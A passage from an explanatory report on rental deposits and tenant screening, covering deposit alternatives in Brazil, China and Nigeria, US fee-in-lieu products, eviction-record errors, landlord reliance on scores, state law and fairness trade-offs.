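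The comparison has no control group, so something other than the score could have changed between the two years. A weakening economy is an unlikely explanation because it should have increased defaults. A local cause is also unlikely, since the changes appeared at almost every dealership. Some of the draft's figures may differ from the final ones, because at least one conclusion changed. The draft found little sign that scoring made dealerships more equally profitable, but the abstract of *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* reports that it did.

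The car lender had much more reason to be strict than a landlord does, because about two thirds of its buyers defaulted, compared with 6.5 percent of the tenants in the example. The lender could also profit from a safe customer by lending more, whereas a landlord has only one flat to offer and might compete for a safe tenant by asking for less cash. The closest equivalent to a larger loan would be to let a safe tenant rent a home that the usual income rule puts out of reach, which would help some tenants without reducing their deposit.

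### Brazil: a score with a guarantee behind it

QuintoAndar, a Brazilian online company that lists rental homes and handles the contracts, advertises that tenants need no guarantor, rental insurance or security deposit. According to its *Impacto e Inovação para o Mercado Imobiliário Brasileiro*, the company instead runs a credit check on the tenant, lets up to four people combine their incomes to pass it, and promises owners that they will receive their rent. In May 2026, the company announced that it would also pay a defaulting tenant's condominium charges, the monthly bill for running the building (QuintoAndar, 2026).

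The lender Creditas sells a similar guarantee through letting agents. According to its *Garantia locatícia*, Creditas checks applicants' credit scores and any bad debts on record, and requires that rent and related charges take no more than 40 percent of their income. It then agrees to pay the landlord if the tenant does not.

Landlords in these schemes give up the deposit because a company has promised to pay them. The company uses the prediction to decide whose rent to guarantee. In the running example, a company that guaranteed only the 700 would lose an average of 175 per tenancy, or about 7 a month over two years. If it guaranteed all 1,000, the average would be 325, or between 13 and 14 a month, so it has a clear reason to refuse the 300. They would then need a landlord willing to accept a deposit or a guarantor.

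The American household in the earlier example would fail the Creditas test because its rent is 54 percent of its income. To pass, it would need to earn $3,250 a month instead of $2,400. Combining incomes, as QuintoAndar allows, could close that gap if a working adult child or friend moved in. Combining incomes doesn't depend on better prediction, and it may be the most useful feature for poorer tenants.

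All of this comes from the companies themselves. *Novas Modelagens para Programas de Aluguel Social Inclusivos* (2026), by FGV Cidades, a research centre at the Brazilian university Fundação Getulio Vargas, independently notes new ways of measuring risk and new kinds of cover for missed rent. That supports the companies' account of how the market works, but does not show that poorer people find it easier to rent. FGV Cidades also reports that the share of the poorest fifth of Brazilians who rent rose from 14.3 to 18.3 percent, but more of them may be renting because they can't afford to buy. Testing whether renting has become easier for them would require the companies' refusal rates at each income level and their losses on the applicants they accept.

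Millions of renters in the United States also use alternatives to the usual deposit, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), but many pay a nonrefundable fee to do so.

### China: a score that tenants can lose

In 2017, the Chinese payments app Alipay began listing flats that people with a high enough Sesame Credit score could rent without a deposit. Sesame Credit is a private score from a company in the same group, based partly on how people pay through the app. People with low scores still had to pay the usual deposit, so the offer was a waiver for safe tenants, like the one for the 700.

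A score of this kind could partly replace a deposit as well as predict risk. People who use it to hire bicycles or borrow money have a reason to protect it, and a tenant who leaves owing rent may find those services harder to get. The tenant pays nothing upfront. The threat works best on people who already have a good score and use it often, and worst on those with little to lose. Without figures on how many of its tenants later missed rent, the Chinese scheme is mainly evidence that a large company thought the terms worth offering.

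### Nigeria: why yearly rent is harder to replace

The Nigerian start-ups that paid landlords a year's rent and collected it from tenants monthly took on much more risk than a landlord who waives a deposit, and most of them failed or struggled. Better scores would have helped, but with so much money at risk, the scores would probably have needed to be very accurate.

Suppose a start-up pays a landlord 12,000 for the year and the tenant stops paying after three months. The start-up loses 9,000 unless it can find another tenant for the remaining nine months. If it accepts the same uncovered loss of 260 as the landlord in the example, it can waive the deposit only for tenants whose risk is below 2.9 percent. The 700 unflagged tenants have a risk of 3.5 percent, so each would have to put down about 1,570, although they needed no deposit when rent was paid monthly.

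The start-up also needs defaults to be spread out. In the example, 65 defaults in 1,000 tenancies are a predictable cost that a company can build into its prices. But the fall of the naira in 2023 hit many tenants at once. The start-up had already paid landlords the year's rent, so it bore the risk of default instead of them.

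## Fees and private guarantees sold in place of deposits

American companies sell deposit replacement products, in which the tenant pays a non-refundable fee instead of a refundable deposit. These companies take on much less risk than the Nigerian start-ups did, because most of them can reclaim from the tenant whatever they pay the landlord. LeaseLock (2025) reports having insured more than two million leases, and according to Kuehnhoff and colleagues, its rival Rhino has served more than six million rental units. Several companies base the fee on an estimate of each tenant's risk, so their products offer some evidence on whether prediction makes moving in cheaper.

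### Who bears the loss

Rhino, Jetty (which merged with Rhino in 2025) and several others sell policies that work like a surety bond, a promise to cover someone else's debt. The tenant pays the premium, but the policy covers the landlord. If the landlord claims for unpaid rent or damage, the company pays up to a limit and then bills the tenant for the full amount. Premiums already paid don't reduce that bill. The National Housing Law Project's memo *Regarding Security Deposit Replacement Products* (2022) suggests thinking of the fee as interest on a loan the size of the deposit.

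LeaseLock sells insurance to the landlord, who waives the deposit and charges each tenant a monthly fee instead. According to LeaseLock, its standard plan in 2020 covered $5,000 of lost rent and damage per lease. A lobbyist for the company told NHLP in 2021 that it had never asked a tenant to repay a claim and did not plan to. On those terms the tenant is insured too, at least until the company changes its practice. Other insurers are stricter. Findigs, for example, makes tenants agree to repay the insurer for claims and collection costs.

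With Obligo, the tenant lets the company charge a bank account or card, up to an agreed limit, if the landlord makes a claim. The fee only lets the tenant keep the deposit money until that charge. A private lease guarantee, such as the one TheGuarantors sells, replaces a parent or other personal guarantor.

| Product | Who has the cover | Who pays for it | What the tenant owes after a claim | Does the price depend on the tenant's risk? |
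|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surety-type policy (Rhino) | Landlord | Tenant | The full claim | Yes |
| Landlord-held cover (LeaseLock) | Landlord | Landlord, who charges the tenant a fee | Nothing to LeaseLock, on its 2021 account; other insurers reclaim | Landlord sets the fee, often for a whole building |
| Billing authorisation (Obligo) | Landlord | Tenant | The full claim | Yes |
| Lease guarantee (TheGuarantors) | Landlord | Tenant | Normally the rent the guarantor paid | Yes |

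The tenant can also owe the landlord any loss above the limit. These differences are easy to get wrong. NCLC corrected its description of LeaseLock's product about two weeks after publishing its report.

### Two years with a deposit or a fee

Suppose the household from the earlier example, which pays $1,300 a month in rent, can choose between a one-month deposit and a monthly fee. LeaseLock told NHLP that its average fee was $22, for homes with an average rent of about $1,400. Tenants in the report by Kuehnhoff and colleagues mentioned monthly fees of $22 to $65, though the $65 fee may have replaced a larger deposit. The table shows what the household would have lost after two years, apart from the rent it paid on time.

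| Terms | Leaves owing nothing | Leaves owing one month's rent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,300 deposit | $0 | $1,300 |
| $22 a month, company reclaims what it pays | $528 | $1,828 |
| $22 a month, company does not reclaim | $528 | $528 |
| $65 a month, company reclaims what it pays | $1,560 | $2,860 |

If a household with a deposit owes a month's rent, it loses the deposit and the debt is settled. Under a surety-type policy, the household gets a bill for $1,300, probably when money is short, on top of the $528 it has already paid in fees. The fee is cheaper than a deposit only if the household misses rent and the insurer doesn't ask for the money back.

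Kuehnhoff and colleagues argue that a tenant who would have got the whole deposit back always pays more with a fee. The table shows the same result but leaves out the value of having $1,300 to use for two years. At 5 percent interest that is worth about $130, so the $22 monthly fee is a bad deal for someone with savings. Someone who would otherwise borrow the deposit at 20 percent would pay about $520 in interest, almost the same as two years of the fee. The $65 monthly fee is equivalent to borrowing at 60 percent. Rhino was much cheaper in early 2022. NHLP estimated that it charged about $8 a month in place of a $1,400 deposit, or roughly 7 percent a year.

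The household has little in savings, so it benefits most from moving sooner. If it paid a fee instead of a deposit, it could move in after just under five months of saving instead of eleven. A monthly fee of $22 would then take about a tenth of the $210 it has left each month after rent and utilities, and a fee of $65 would take almost a third.

A fee makes more sense for a few months than for a long tenancy. The total reaches $1,300 after about five years at $22 a month, or after 20 months at $65. The price can also rise when the lease renews. One Rhino customer paid about $221 in each of the first two years and $574 in the third. If the household could switch to a deposit as soon as it had saved one, it would pay $22 a month for about seven months, or $154 in total.

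### Access for tenants without savings

The companies' best argument is that some people can afford the rent but not the deposit. *The Renter Liquidity Gap* (Jovanovic, 2026), an article on LeaseLock's website, reports that the company received thousands of messages from renters between late 2024 and June 2026. Landlords had already approved some of these renters, and one had the first month's rent ready and needed only the deposit. Jovanovic also cites an industry survey of more than a million apartment residents, in which 57 percent called deposit alternatives important to their financial health.

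Tenants also seem to choose the fee when they can. The sponsor of a 2021 bill in the Texas Legislature said that 92 percent of tenants offered the fee chose it, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large a deposit they turned down. Kuehnhoff and colleagues describe a tenant whose landlord wanted either four months' rent as a deposit or a replacement product. Another tenant had to choose between a $3,500 deposit and Obligo, which would not reveal its price until the tenant had committed to it.

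Some landlords don't let tenants choose between a fee and a deposit. Kuehnhoff and colleagues found tenants who had to pay a fee even though they had the cash for a deposit, and one who had paid a full deposit years earlier but whose new building manager wanted a monthly fee. For these tenants, the product adds a cost without improving access. LeaseLock now recommends that landlords offer its insurance alongside deposits, which would answer this objection if they did. NHLP also worries that landlords could charge tenants more than the insurance costs and keep the difference.

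### Better cover for landlords

Landlords also have reasons to prefer these products. In *The Affordability and Protection Illusion* (Jovanovic, 2026), LeaseLock argues that the average balance at move-out is more than three times the average deposit, and that landlords recover at most 15 to 20 percent of it. LeaseLock's *The Fundamental Problem With Security Deposits (It's Not What You Think)* reports an average loss of more than $300 per home after landlords have used up the deposit, based on over 500,000 move-out records. If that is right, a fee of $528 over two years isn't obviously excessive for insurance that replaces the deposit and covers part of the remaining loss. The fee is harder to justify when the company reclaims its payments from the tenant, because it then has to cover only running costs and the debts the company fails to collect.

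Jovanovic also argues that landlords shouldn't simply waive deposits. Tenants who later owe money may face a debt collector and a damaged credit record, and some may have taken on a rent they could not afford. Both dangers remain when a tenant pays a fee instead. If a surety company reclaims its payment from the tenant, the tenant owes the same debt to a different creditor, and the fee slightly raises the monthly cost.

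Replacing deposits also saves landlords paperwork, because they no longer have to hold the money, itemise deductions and return the rest on time. LeaseLock quotes a manager at a large landlord who faced lawsuits every week over a few hundred dollars. Kuehnhoff told Carrns that the products give landlords the benefits of a deposit without the cost of complying with tenant protection laws. LeaseLock and Kuehnhoff are partly describing the same saving, since itemised deductions let tenants check what their landlord has kept.

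### Proof that the tenant owes the money

With a deposit, the tenant can usually challenge the landlord's itemised deductions in court. Under its published terms, Obligo needs no proof of damage before paying a landlord and does not judge individual charges except in cases of fraud or abuse. It then collects the money from the tenant, who may also face a bank overdraft charge if their account is empty.

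Obligo told Carrns that it sends several notices, waits 14 days before charging the tenant and offers interest-free instalments. It encourages landlords to provide documents and requires them where local law does. Rhino has answered similar criticism by saying that renters can submit evidence against a claim and that it stops working with landlords who repeatedly misbehave. These safeguards could help, but a company that depends on landlords choosing its product has a reason not to question their claims too closely.

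In a dispute recounted by NHLP, a Rhino customer paid $45 a month for a policy with a limit of $7,200, more than twice the original deposit. The landlord claimed $3,500, a full month's rent, because the tenants had returned the keys two days late, and another $2,500 for damage that the customer disputed. Rhino paid the landlord $6,000 and sought the money from the customer. A landlord with an ordinary deposit could also have made false deductions, but would have had to sue for anything above the deposit.

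Nobody has published good figures on how often this happens. Kuehnhoff and colleagues took many of their tenant stories from Reddit, complaint sites and customer reviews, including pages showing only one-star ratings, so the stories are evidence of what can go wrong but not of how common it is. The companies' own terms are better evidence that fees are non-refundable and that most tenants remain liable for claims.

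### Fees that depend on the tenant

Rhino's pricing rules, filed in New York in 2022, listed the tenant's credit score, the length of the lease, and whether the tenant was a student, self-employed, retired or renting for the first time. Obligo uses a machine learning model whose inputs include location, property type, bank balance and the size of the deposit relative to the rent. In August 2026, NCLC's *What States Can Do About Security Deposit Alternative Products* objected that such pricing is opaque and likely to cost the most for people least able to pay.

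The objection is fair, but risky tenants need far less cash for a risk-based fee than for a risk-based deposit. Under the formula, each of the 300 riskier tenants in the running example needed a deposit of about 3,070. Insuring against their defaults would cost an average of 675 per tenant, or 28 a month over two years. A real insurer would have to charge more to cover damage and running costs, but a tenant with a few hundred dollars in savings could still pay the fee far more easily than the deposit.

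Actual fees seem to be well above the cost of the risk for safe tenants. If the household had the same 3.5 percent risk as the 700 safer tenants in that example, a landlord who waived the household's $1,300 deposit would lose an average of about $46 in missed rent, while the household would pay $528 in fees to avoid the deposit. Part of the difference pays for damage and for any cover above $1,300, but a landlord who trusted the prediction could waive the deposit and charge nothing.

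Regulators could test whether prices are fair by comparing the fees a company collects from each risk group with the claims it pays, minus what it recovers from tenants. Kuehnhoff and colleagues want state insurance regulators to investigate companies that pay out only a small share of their premiums. NCLC goes further, proposing that the products insure the tenant who pays for them. Tenants would then get more for the fee, but the fee would rise and they would have less reason to avoid a claim.

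### Private lease guarantees

A lease guarantee mainly helps applicants who fail a landlord's income or credit rules and have no relative to sign for them. Elsa Liao, a risk manager at TheGuarantors, says in Student Housing Business that landlords typically want a monthly income of two to three times the rent, or perhaps five times the rent from a personal guarantor. The usual minimum credit score for students is about 650 in the Northeast and on the West Coast, and 600 in the South. The company's policy typically costs less than one month's rent. The article is sponsored, so it is better evidence of what the company offers than of how well the policy works.

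A price just under one month's rent would be high. If a default costs five months' rent, one month's rent would cover the expected loss from a tenant with a 20 percent risk of default, before the company's expenses. That price would be about 8 percent of the rent on a one-year lease, whereas French landlords pay 2.5 to 5 percent for insurance against unpaid rent. Safer tenants may pay much less, since TheGuarantors bases its price on the rent, the tenant's finances and the amount of cover.

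The household in the example earns less than twice its rent, so it would fail the usual income test. A guarantee might get it accepted, but if the household had to pay close to $1,300 upfront, it would need almost as much cash as for the deposit. It might also have to pay a deposit, as one New York landlord asked a tenant for both a policy from TheGuarantors and a cash deposit. TheGuarantors can also turn applicants down, and a company that has to cover its losses from fees has good reason to refuse the riskiest.

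TheGuarantors uses machine learning to accept applicants and set prices. Its models use income, savings, credit history, unpaid bills and local rent growth. Software also searches social media and the web for signs that tenants are unhappy with a building or its managers, so other people's complaints about the landlord might make an applicant look riskier.

Liao claims that the algorithm is "85 percent accurate at identifying default risk", compared with 55 percent for income and credit score, but does not define accuracy. If it means the share of all tenants classified correctly, the algorithm does worse than predicting that everyone will pay, which would be 93.5 percent accurate in the running example. If it means that the algorithm correctly identifies 85 percent of defaulters and 85 percent of payers, the algorithm is much better than the French models, but about 72 percent of the tenants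 it flagged would still have paid.

### State laws in 2026

Several states now regulate fees that replace deposits, including Texas since September 2021. A Texas landlord who offers a fee must also offer an ordinary deposit, and may not use the applicant's choice to decide whether to accept them. Under the Texas Legislature's *Fee in Lieu of Security Deposit* (2021), an insurer can reclaim from the tenant only what it paid the landlord, and must show the tenant the evidence. The tenant can use any defence against the insurer that would have worked against the landlord.

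Florida's law, set out in the Florida Senate's *Fee in lieu of security deposit* (2024), has similar protections for leases signed or renewed since July 2023. The landlord must tell the tenant about any debt and then wait at least 15 days before making a claim with an itemised list and supporting documents. The insurer has a year from the end of the tenancy to seek repayment. The fee can't rise during the lease, and the tenant can switch to a deposit at any time, so the fee can serve as a short bridge, as in the $154 example. But Florida doesn't cap deposits, so a landlord can set one so high that few tenants could switch.

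Cincinnati and Atlanta require larger landlords to accept either deposit insurance or payment of the deposit in instalments when a tenant asks. Rhino campaigned for "renter's choice" laws of this type, and by 2021 lawmakers in at least ten other states were planning similar bills, according to The Intercept (2021). The National Apartment Association's *Security Deposits* opposes requiring the association's members to accept an "unproven" alternative.

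NCLC would rather make ordinary deposits easier to pay. Seattle already lets tenants with leases of six months or longer spread the deposit over six months. For the household in the example, this would mean paying about $217 a month, slightly more than the $210 it has left, but the money would be refundable.

In March 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began considering a rule on unfair or deceptive rental fees. NCLC (2026) urged the Commission to apply the rule to the whole rental market, without exemptions.

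Massachusetts has the strictest plan, but Rau's *A Monthly Fee Instead of a Security Deposit?* explains that it takes effect only if the state housing office issues regulations. In May 2026 Kuehnhoff and colleagues still cited it only as a power to make rules. Total fees could not exceed one month's rent, however long the tenant stayed. According to MassLandlords' *2024 Changes to Security Deposit Law, Explained*, landlords would have to offer the fee to every applicant they approved and could not vary it by income or credit score. They could still use a credit score to reject an applicant.

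## Errors in the records and reliance on the score

A mistake in an applicant's file doesn't change a blanket deposit, because every tenant pays the same. Under risk-based terms, a mistake that moved a safe tenant in the running example from the 700 to the 300 would raise their deposit from nothing to about 3,070. If landlords used scores only to waive deposits, the tenant would lose the waiver and pay 1,000. The fifth premise is that landlords and regulators can keep such errors, as well as discrimination, within acceptable limits. The harm these errors do depends partly on the records and partly on whether landlords consider more than the score.

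### Someone else's court case

*The Scarlet E* (Benfer, 2026) recounts how every landlord refused Randy Dillard Jr. when he applied for his first flat in New York about ten years ago. Screening companies had attached his father's eviction case to him because they had the same name. Randy Dillard Sr. had rented a flat in the Bronx with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covers most of the rent. When the ceiling collapsed, the housing authority stopped paying, and the landlord filed for eviction instead of making repairs.

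False matches like this come from loose searches. According to the National Consumer Law Center, a federal case against RealPage revealed search rules that required an exact match only on the last name. The first name, middle name and date of birth only had to be similar. A loose search misses fewer of the applicant's own records but returns more records that belong to other people.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have an eviction filing, and a loose search also attaches a stranger's filing to 1 percent of the other 950. About 60 reports will show a filing, and roughly one in six of those filings will belong to someone else.

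Checking the matches would not cost much. *Asymmetrical Tenancies* (Gold, 2025) cites court filings in which RealPage disclosed paying a data broker $0.22 for court records, while verifying them by hand cost $7. At $7 each, checking all 60 reports that show a filing would cost $420, or 42 cents for each of the 1,000 applicants, compared with a typical application fee of $50.

Companies still seldom check by hand unless someone disputes the record or the landlord asks. Checking takes time, and landlords want reports almost at once. A landlord with other applicants waiting also loses little from a false match, but could lose months of rent if the report misses a real eviction. According to the CFPB, companies may include poorly verified negative information because landlords worry so much about losses.

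### Cases without a clear outcome

Even when a court case belongs to the applicant, the report may not show how it ended. The Network for Public Health Law (2021) cites a study of 105,272 eviction cases from 2014 to 2017 in Cook County, which includes Chicago. Of these cases, 39 percent ended without an eviction. In a National Consumer Law Center survey of lawyers and advisers who help renters, 76 percent had seen reports with missing or wrong outcomes, and 81 percent had seen reports that listed cases the tenant had won. The survey percentages count respondents who had seen a problem, so they do not measure how common the problems are in reports.

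A filing that did not lead to eviction may still be informative. In the American ledgers, landlords usually waited until a tenant owed two months' rent before going to court, so a tenant who later settled may have been seriously behind. But the case against Dillard Sr. followed a collapsed ceiling and a halted subsidy, and a model given only the filing will treat both tenants alike.

Screening companies could not always report how an eviction case ended even if they tried, because the courts' own records are often unclear. Porton, Gromis and Desmond (2021), in *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records*, examined more than 3.6 million court records from 12 American states. On average, 22 percent of the records were ambiguous about the outcome or misrepresented the tenant's history.

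The problems varied greatly between states, according to *New Research Shows Eviction Record Inaccuracies Can Skew Eviction Rates* (2020), a summary by the housing advocacy group NLIHC. The inaccuracy rate was 7.4 percent in Connecticut and 46.6 percent in South Carolina. Some records had no outcome, or one that could not be interpreted. Others were duplicates, or "serial" cases in which a landlord filed repeatedly against the same tenant at the same address. Serial cases made up 43 percent of South Carolina's records but only 4 percent of Hawaii's. After the researchers corrected for all these problems, South Carolina's eviction rate fell from 21.3 to 11.5 percent.

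The error rate for screening reports could differ from 22 percent, because a company might remove duplicates before selling a report or add false matches of its own. Whether a serial case counts as an error depends on whether the records are used to count evictions or to identify late payment. Five filings in one tenancy do not mean five evictions, but they may well mean that the tenant often paid late. A fair score would have to treat them as one troubled tenancy and allow for states where landlords file repeatedly as a way of collecting rent.

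Federal law bars screening companies from reporting most eviction cases after seven years, but 53 percent of the advisers had seen older cases in reports. Benfer notes that landlords in many states can name every member of a household in a filing, so a child can get an eviction record years before being old enough to sign a lease.

### How landlords read the reports

A landlord who reads a report carefully could catch some of these problems. To test whether landlords do, Wonyoung So recruited 209 self-identified American landlords through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks (*Which Information Matters?*, 2022). Each judged 25 invented, unnamed applicants with fair credit scores. Five applicants had a clean record and 20 had a criminal or eviction record. The landlords could accept an applicant, refuse, or accept with a deposit of up to three months' rent.

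Some landlords saw only that a record existed. Others also saw the details, such as whether a judge had dismissed the case. The rest saw a risk score of low, medium or high, and had to click a link for the details. The score was medium for eviction cases that were dismissed, settled or unresolved, and high for those that ended in an eviction order.

The table, calculated from the paper's regression results, shows how many applicants with eviction records the landlords accepted. They accepted more than 90 percent of applicants with no record.

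| What the landlord saw | Case dismissed, settled or unresolved | Eviction order |
|---|---|---|
| Only that a record existed | 74% | 73% |
| The details, without a score | 74% | 68% |
| A score, with the details behind a link | 65% | 42% |

Seeing the details did not help applicants whose cases had ended without an eviction. Landlords who saw the details were slightly less willing to accept people with eviction orders, but the difference could be due to chance. The paper concludes that landlords treat a filing as if it were an eviction. In written explanations, 49 percent of landlords described a blanket policy on eviction records, while 60 percent mentioned weighing the details of criminal records. Still, when no score was shown, landlords accepted about seven in ten applicants with an eviction record.

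The score made much more difference than the details, especially for people with eviction orders. So attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated judgement even when other valid information is available. The experiment is only moderate evidence of that. Its scores always agreed with the records, so it could not test whether landlords would notice a wrong one. Some landlords may also have followed the score because they did not click the link. The score did help landlords distinguish an unresolved filing from an eviction, although they became less willing to accept tenants with either.

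In the experiment, when landlords who saw a score asked for a deposit, they wanted an average of about 1.25 months' rent from low-risk applicants, 1.6 from medium-risk ones and 1.75 from high-risk ones. Landlords who saw details but no score asked for 1.6 to 1.7 months' rent whatever the record. Scores therefore made deposits vary with risk, but only by about half a month's rent, whereas the formula in the running example set one deposit at nothing and another at three months' rent.

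These landlords had no money at stake, and nobody could verify that they were landlords. About 87 percent managed ten homes or fewer. Large companies may behave differently, and the paper predicts that they rely on automated results even more because they process so many applications.

### Landlords who see only a score

Most of the California landlords in TechEquity's survey received a score or recommendation. Thirty-seven percent said they followed these results, while 60 percent said they reviewed each one. The 60 percent figure is consistent with the industry's claim that landlords often override recommendations, but a landlord can review every recommendation and still accept nearly all of them.

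In the same survey, 38 percent of landlords received a score or recommendation without the underlying report, so they cannot see that an eviction case belongs to the applicant's father, or that the tenant won it. Landlords who receive the full report may not read it either. In a National Consumer Law Center survey, 46 percent of advisers said private landlords rarely or never looked at the underlying information.

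Setting deposits by score could increase this reliance, because a written scale that fixes the deposit for each range of scores would discourage landlords from making an exception when the file looks wrong. The scale would need a rule for disputed records, such as ignoring them until the screening company has checked them.

### Sealing cases when landlords file them

Courts can prevent some of these problems by sealing a case, which closes the record to the public. *The "Scarlet E"* (Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues, 2025) examines an Illinois law that did this for cases filed during the pandemic. The law, which took effect on 17 May 2021, required courts to seal new cases as soon as landlords filed them, and to seal older cases that had been public since as early as March 2020. From April 2022, new cases were public again.

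The researchers searched for Cook County cases in a company's database of Illinois court records. It still contained more than 96 percent of the cases that courts had sealed after filing, but only 0.4 percent of those sealed at filing between December 2021 and March 2022. Sealing a case does not delete copies that companies have already made, so courts have to seal it before companies can copy it.

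The database also had gaps. In the four months after sealing ended, the court labelled 91 percent of new cases as public, but only 68 percent appeared in the database. A landlord relying on it would have missed many real filings. Errors in screening data therefore help some applicants, though they harm others.

Liao and colleagues studied how a public record affects tenants by comparing people whose landlords filed in the four months before and after the April 2022 change. A public record raised the share who moved within a year by 5.5 percentage points, from about 29 to about 35 percent. It also raised the share living "doubled up", which the researchers measured as moving into a home where someone else already lived, by 3.1 points, from about 19 to 22 percent.

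The researchers suggest that tenants with a public eviction record give up looking for their own lease sooner and move in with relatives or friends, which may explain why they don't find it harder to move, as one might expect. Dillard Jr. also moved in with relatives, whose different last name kept them off the landlords' lists.

The study found no effect on the use of homelessness services, and the estimate was precise enough that a large effect is unlikely. Its estimates for credit scores and debts were too imprecise to rule out serious harm. The results on moving are less certain than the database results, because the researchers could match only a quarter of the tenants to address histories. Tenants sued in spring also tend to move at different times from those sued in winter. The researchers checked for this using filings from before the pandemic and found that, by two years after the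 filing, the remaining difference in moving was about what the seasons would explain.

Sealing also removes accurate information that might help predict missed rent. Liao and colleagues warn that if landlords stopped trusting background checks, they might raise rents and deposits, or avoid applicants they suspect of having a record. The temporary Illinois law was unsuitable for testing this. If landlords responded to permanent sealing by raising deposits, tenants with past court cases would be accepted more easily, but everyone would need more cash to move in.

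More than 20 states and Washington, D.C. restrict access to some eviction records, but according to Benfer, only California and Colorado protect them from the moment of filing.

### Correcting an error in time

The main federal law on errors in these reports is the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It treats screening companies as credit reporting agencies and requires them to use reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. A landlord who rejects someone because of a report must tell them so and name the company that supplied it. The applicant can then dispute the information, and the company has 30 days to investigate.

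Few landlords will hold a flat for 30 days. In the National Consumer Law Center survey, 66 percent of advisers had seen a tenant get an error corrected only after the home had gone. In 86 percent of responses, advisers had seen landlords ignore a dispute and refuse the tenant or let the home to someone else. Only 17 percent had seen a landlord wait for the result. Tenants probably seek advice mostly when a dispute is going badly, so these figures may make disputes look less effective than they are. But the delay is a problem for anyone who needs a home soon. A legal aid lawyer in Virginia described property software that prevented landlords from setting up a tenant's account until the screening program had accepted the applicant.

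Other tenants never learn that they have something to dispute. Nearly half of the advisers said private landlords rarely or never sent the required notice. In a TechEquity survey of more than 1,000 California renters, 76 percent said their landlord or property manager had screened them, and only 3 percent named a screening company.

An excessive deposit would be easier to put right than a refusal. The tenant could pay it, move in, dispute the record and get the difference back a month later. This works only for people who can raise the money. A household with $300 in savings would lose the flat either way, unless the landlord agreed to collect the extra deposit only after the company had resolved the dispute.

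### Enforcement since 2023

In October 2023 TransUnion and its tenant screening subsidiary agreed to pay $15 million to settle charges by the FTC and the CFPB. This included $11 million in compensation for consumers and a $4 million penalty, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and FTC announce settlements with TransUnion* (2023). Multifamily Dive reports that the agencies alleged the subsidiary often listed several developments in one eviction case as separate evictions until April 2021. They also alleged that it misreported outcomes and failed to keep sealed cases out of its reports. The court order requires the subsidiary to take specific steps to make its eviction records more accurate. RealPage had earlier paid $3 million over its loose name matching.

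Federal policy has since become less strict. In May 2025 the CFPB (2025) withdrew many of its guidance documents. These included opinions on background screening and on matching people by name alone, according to *Regulatory Reversal*, an article by the law firm Hudson Cook. The Act still requires accuracy, but companies now have less official guidance on what that means in practice.

In October 2025 the CFPB also published its view that the Act generally overrides state laws on broad areas of credit reporting (Orrick, *CFPB withdraws FCRA interpretive rule and clarifies state preemption*, 2025). This could weaken state limits on what screening companies may report. It probably threatens sealing laws less, since they control what courts release. The FTC still brings cases about rental housing, but its November 2026 action against Progress Residential, the country's largest manager of single-family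 rental homes, concerned hidden fees, not wrong records (FTC, 2026).

### The industry's reply

In a statement quoted in WTOP's *TransUnion accused of illegal practice with rental background checks* (2023), TransUnion said it had improved how it reports evictions while working with the regulators, and predicted that its changes would soon become the industry standard. Improvement is plausible for some errors, since software can combine several entries from one court case and a company can leave out any filing whose outcome it doesn't know.

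It is hard to tell whether tenant screening reports have become more accurate. As of 2023, nobody had done a rigorous study of errors in them, according to the National Consumer Law Center, although the FTC published one on ordinary credit reports in 2012. Researchers could take a random sample of tenant reports, review them with the applicants, and check each disputed case at the courthouse. Regulators would then know how many people a risk-based deposit might overcharge because of errors.

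Screening companies also argue that automated tools are more consistent and less biased than people. Landlords' own judgement is not a high standard. Research cited by So found that small landlords often rely on gut feeling and may consider how clean an applicant's children look, which a score based on payment and court records at least excludes.

A tool that scores applicants consistently also repeats its mistakes. If one landlord misjudges an applicant, the next may still accept them, but when a screening company attaches the wrong eviction case to an applicant, every landlord who buys its report sees that case. The applicant may pay a new application fee each time.

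## Unequal effects and the law on automated tenant decisions

Even a score that uses only correct records can burden some groups more than others. The second half of the fifth premise is that landlords and regulators can keep such discrimination within acceptable limits. The main US law on this is the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits housing discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. A landlord breaks it by asking Black applicants for more money because they are Black, and may also break it by applying one scale to everyone if that scale has a disparate impact, meaning that it burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification.

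### How scores differ by race without using race

A company can leave race out of its model and still produce scores that differ by race, because the facts it does use, such as credit history, differ by race too. Plaintiffs suing SafeRent Solutions in Massachusetts alleged that in October 2021 the median credit score was 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers, according to Judge Angel Kelley's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023). The shares with subprime scores were 18.3, 31.5 and 45.1 percent, respectively. If renters resemble consumers in general, a landlord who required deposits only from applicants with subprime scores would require them from nearly half of Black applicants and fewer than one in five white applicants.

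Much of this gap has little to do with how reliably people pay their rent. The same plaintiffs alleged that in 2017 Black families owned less than seven cents for every dollar of white families' wealth. A family with so little in reserve can easily miss a card payment after their car breaks down. Karpinski (2025), in *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs*, traces the gap to discrimination in lending and employment, and suggests that counting rent payments might narrow it. Wrong records add to the problem. Karpinski cites a CFPB finding that matching records to people by name alone probably causes more errors for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, because their surnames are less varied.

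Dropping credit history would not necessarily close the gap, since income, savings and eviction records also differ between groups. But a landlord who asks everyone for a month's rent as a deposit will also exclude a larger share of Black applicants than white applicants, because Black applicants are less likely to have the money. Scoring should therefore be compared with the blanket rule it would replace, not with a rule that affects all groups equally.

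### Two standards of fairness that conflict

Suppose the 1,000 tenants in the running example belong to two groups of 500, and 5.5 percent of group A and 7.5 percent of group B default. The score flags 100 people in group A and 200 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Tenants flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Default rate among the flagged | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Default rate among the unflagged | 3.5% | 3.5% |
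| Payers flagged by mistake | 86.5 of 472.5 (18%) | 173 of 462.5 (37%) |
| Defaulters caught | 13.5 of 27.5 (49%) | 27 of 37.5 (72%) |

The score treats the groups equally in that a flag means the same risk in both. But among people who would have paid, those in group B are twice as likely to be flagged as those in group A. A difference of only two percentage points in default rates is enough to cause this.

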